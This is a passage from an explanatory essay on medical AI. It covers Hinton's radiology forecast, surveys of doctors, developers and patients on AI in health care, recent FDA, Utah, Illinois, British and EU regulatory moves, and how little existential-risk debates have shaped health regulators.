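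Hinton was partly right about the technology. Armitage cites studies in which AI outperformed clinicians at detecting breast cancer and significant prostate cancer on scans. But detecting one disease very well is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes deciding which scan a patient needs, comparing it with older ones, talking to surgeons and carrying out procedures. Faster reading can also increase demand, since doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

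American radiologists train for about five years after medical school. If hospitals had followed his advice and stopped training new ones in 2016, a shortage would have begun around 2021 and taken years to fix.

People often cite Hinton's forecast about radiologists against his later warnings about extinction. Its failure is some evidence that a brilliant AI researcher can misjudge how a technology will change a profession. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because his mistake was about how hospitals divide up work. It also doesn't show that radiologists' jobs are safe for another ten years, since AI can now do much more than analyse images.

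Other people who worked with medical AI were more cautious. *The “Magical Theory” of AI in Medicine* (Lorenzini, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, 2024) analysed 30 interviews from 2021 and 2022 with professionals in medicine, law, ethics and computing, most of them European. A few thought AI might replace doctors because it is faster, cheaper and more accurate. Most thought it should assist doctors, and several complained that others treat it as magic.

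### How clinicians and patients divide

Studies of medical AI often sort people into camps, but these camps are not necessarily a sign of polarisation. One example is *Forecasting the future of smart hospitals* (Jovy-Klein, Stead and colleagues, 2024), a study of hospitals that use AI and linked data throughout their work. In it, 39 German-speaking experts answered questions about 23 predictions for the period to 2042. They could see one another's comments and revise their answers, a procedure known as a real-time Delphi study.

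On the questions about AI, the software found a group of 29 "AI enthusiasts" and a group of 7 "AI critics". The enthusiasts expected hospitals to adopt AI sooner and with greater effect. The critics shared no particular prediction and disagreed with the majority in different ways. The groups differ more over what will happen than over what should happen, so a critic could hope to be wrong.

The experts reached consensus on 11 of the 23 predictions, but for most predictions only half of them had to pick the same date out of five. For example, 61 per cent expected AI to be improving administration, diagnosis and treatment in hospitals by about 2032. The team finished collecting answers in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than a quarter of the experts worked in hospitals or care.

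Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,708 doctors in 14 Chinese provinces between May and September 2025 for *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*. Seventy-eight per cent expected to be ready within five years to use AI that prescribes drugs. But when they had to choose, 66 per cent valued their own autonomy above the AI's effectiveness, so most wanted a doctor to keep the final say.

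Zhang and colleagues divided the doctors into 1,358 "optimists" and 1,350 "pragmatists", but the two groups' answers differed much less than those labels suggest.

| Answer | Optimists | Pragmatists |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to use prescribing AI within five years | 82% | 75% |
| AI will improve the quality of care | 81% | 64% |
| AI prescribing is useful where standard guidelines exist | 81% | 67% |
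| Strongly insist that AI explain its prescriptions | 13% | 22% |

Most people in both groups want the technology, but the groups differ over conditions. The even split between them is also uncertain. When the team repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the data, optimists averaged 64.5 per cent, and their share typically varied by about 16 points between resamples.

Heavy use of medical AI was the best predictor of optimism, with an odds ratio of about 3. If 40 per cent of light users were optimists (an invented figure), that ratio would mean about 67 per cent of heavy users were too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in experience cause the differences in optimism, but a single survey can't show that. Doctors who already like AI probably use it more, and the same may be true of the American workers in Anthropic's study.

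#### Developers who find ethics in the way

People who build medical AI can be less patient than the doctors who would use it. *Role of Ethics in Developing AI-Based Applications in Medicine* (Weidener and Fischer, 2024) analysed interviews with seven developers in Germany. Some considered ethics fundamental because biased data can cause a system to miss disease in some groups of patients. Others put performance or profit first. Two described ethics as an obstacle, and one of them said, "Please stop bothering me on the topic of ethics in AI."

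The other, a data scientist, was more conflicted, and thought that ethics could prevent any meaningful progress but also that commercial pressure makes companies lose sight of boundaries they ought to watch. Both can be true, so sorting the seven interviewees into accelerators and restrainers would mean ignoring half of what this person said. Weidener and Fischer suspect that the complaints were really about how long ethics committees take to give approval. If so, faster approval might satisfy some of these developers without lowering any standard. Seven interviews are too few to show how common these views are.

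#### Patients

For *Cautious optimism* (2025), Townsend, Hodge and colleagues questioned 20 people in Britain in late 2024, 17 of whom belonged to a minority or marginalised group. Eleven trusted medical AI with reservations or only some of the time, and four didn't trust it. All 20 named at least three ways it might do harm. Facial recognition on a phone can mistake one man's identical twin for him, and he worried that a hospital system might bring up his brother's records and give him the wrong drug.

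The most common worry, raised by 15 people, was unequal access. Some feared that care delivered through an app would exclude older people, disabled people or those without a smartphone. This is a reason for caution about how hospitals introduce AI, but a general slowdown wouldn't help people who want the technology and can't get it.

In larger American surveys, doctors are warmer towards AI than patients are. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,200 physicians, 66 per cent said they used AI in their work, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Thirty-five per cent were more excited than concerned, 25 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 40 per cent were equally excited and concerned. That gives a polarisation score of 0.59, a little below the 0.67 that an even spread across the three answers would give. Managers are keener still. *ETHICS of AI Adoption and Deployment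 in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey in which 95 per cent of senior health care leaders expected generative AI to transform their industry.

In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked American adults about the pace of AI adoption in health care. Three quarters worried more that providers would adopt AI too fast, before understanding the risks, while 23 per cent worried more that they would move too slowly. Sixty per cent would have been uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. The survey is old, and many respondents will since have asked a chatbot about a symptom, but Pew's later comparison of experts and the public also found public doubt. Although medicine is the example that advocates of speed use most, only 44 per cent of the public expected AI to improve medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 84 per cent of AI experts.

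### What regulators have decided

Governments have loosened some rules on medical AI since 2025 and tightened others, mostly according to what the product does.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions. American law exempts such software from device regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. The FDA had previously held that software giving one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, generally counted as a device. Under the new guidance, it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option makes medical sense, if the software meets the other conditions.

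The FDA also widened its category of "general wellness" products. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can now qualify if its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosing or treating disease. This was a change of direction, since six months earlier the FDA had sent the company Whoop a warning letter over such a feature.

The worked example suggests a drawback of exempting products from device regulation. Companies save time at the start, but they also have no duty to report injuries to the FDA, so the agency may take longer to notice a flaw. This drawback is small for a step counter but larger for software whose advice a tired doctor accepts without checking, even if the reasons are on the screen.

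Utah has gone further with one narrow task. In January 2026 it announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone. This is a sensible way to reduce $D$, since a flaw that affects many patients should appear early, though a review of 250 renewals could easily miss a dangerous mistake that happens once in a thousand. Utah's choice of task has some support among doctors: in Zhang and colleagues' survey, 55 per cent of the Chinese doctors named the decision to continue an existing treatment as a good place to start.

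Illinois did roughly the opposite for therapy. A law of August 2025 forbids companies to offer therapy by AI and forbids therapists to let AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients in their place. Therapists can still use it for notes and appointments. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The law protects people from a chatbot that handles a suicidal patient badly, but it may also leave someone who can't afford a therapist with nothing, or with a general chatbot that makes no claim to be one. (It is also the kind of state law that a federal ban on state AI rules might override.)

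Britain has concentrated on monitoring products after release. Since June 2025 manufacturers have had to monitor their devices more actively and report most serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30. The government also set up a national commission that year to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Its medicines regulator runs the AI Airlock, in which companies test products under supervision. If the monitoring works, Britain could safely approve some products earlier.

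The European Union has been moving towards lighter rules. Its AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk, which adds duties to those already in device law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties for products such as medical devices until as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed simplifying device law and no longer applying the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly to medical devices. Manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy two sets of rules for one product. Critics replied that device law covers bias and other risks specific to AI less thoroughly.

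### Does AI need its own kind of assessment?

Public bodies and insurers use health technology assessment to judge whether a drug, device or procedure, even a safe one, does enough good to justify its price. They also assess how it would affect patients, staff and fairness.

In an invented example, a hospital pays £300,000 a year for software that gives its patients a total of 15 extra years of healthy life, so each year gained costs £20,000. A hospital with a third of the patients pays the same licence fee and gains five years, at £60,000 each. The software is equally accurate in both hospitals, but it may be good value only for the larger one.

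*What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues, 2021) reviews the arguments for giving AI special treatment. Some AI systems go on learning after approval, so the product patients encounter a year later may differ from the one an agency assessed. The reasoning of AI systems is often opaque. People expect too much of them, partly because they assume that a computer's answer must be better than a person's. The systems also raise new questions about privacy and responsibility, and they often perform worse in ordinary hospitals than in tests.

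AI can also spread a mistake through a whole health system, whereas one doctor's mistake affects only their own patients. For example, if doctors had often recorded the billing code that pays most, an AI trained on those records would learn that the expensive procedure is normal and recommend it everywhere.

These are good reasons to assess AI carefully, but they don't all show that it needs a separate system. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, so opacity is not new to medicine. How well surgical robots work also depends on who uses them and where. Most AI products that the FDA had approved by the time of the review were "locked", meaning they always gave the same result for the same data. An agency can assess a locked product much like any other device, although the product may become outdated as medicine changes.

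The review may also overstate agreement on this. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues searched for articles that discussed AI and technology assessment together with ethics, law or policy, and 28 of the articles they selected discussed what makes AI different. Someone who thought the ordinary methods were adequate had less reason to write such an article.

Continuous learning is the best argument for new rules, but regulators have responded by adapting existing device regulation rather than replacing it. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can describe planned software changes and how it will test them, and get the changes approved along with the product. Updates within the plan don't need a new application. Assessment agencies have a harder job because they would have to keep checking whether a changing product is still worth its price, and Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues note that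 the agencies aren't yet equipped to do this.

### Has the wider quarrel reached health regulators?

The argument about superintelligence has had very little visible effect on these decisions. The American, British and European measures described above all depend on what a product does, who checks its advice and what happens if it is wrong, not on how likely AI is to cause extinction. The FDA regulates products by their intended medical use, so it has no obvious power to stop a company from training a general model, whatever the agency's staff think about the danger.

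Evidence from the WHO is similar. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, examined eight reports in which the organisation tried to anticipate future technologies. The reports dealt with specific uses of AI and practical problems such as poor data. They rarely mentioned superintelligence or existential risk, and then mostly in introductions. Tucker argues that the WHO framed AI in ways that suited its existing policies and its authority over global health, rather than simply giving a neutral reading of the evidence. Six of the eight reports date from 2021 or 2022, before the pause letter, so they can't show that the WHO considered the later arguments and dismissed them.

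The political push for faster AI development has influenced health technology regulation more than the fear of extinction has. The FDA relaxed its guidance under a president who opposes heavy regulation of AI, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the changes as a way to encourage innovation. The agency decided that single recommendations and wrist-worn blood pressure estimates needed less checking, though no new trial had shown that they were safer than before. In Europe, the politics of AI affects health technology more directly because the AI Act is a general law. When the Commission decided that Europe needed lighter AI rules to compete, it included medical devices in the package.

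Health regulators mostly ask their usual questions, while politicians influence how much evidence is enough to answer them. Politicians have the most influence over products that only just fall inside or outside the rules, such as wellness gadgets and decision support tools, because an official can change which of these the rules cover without a new law. They have much less influence over a new cancer drug, which still has to go through human trials even if an AI system designed it.
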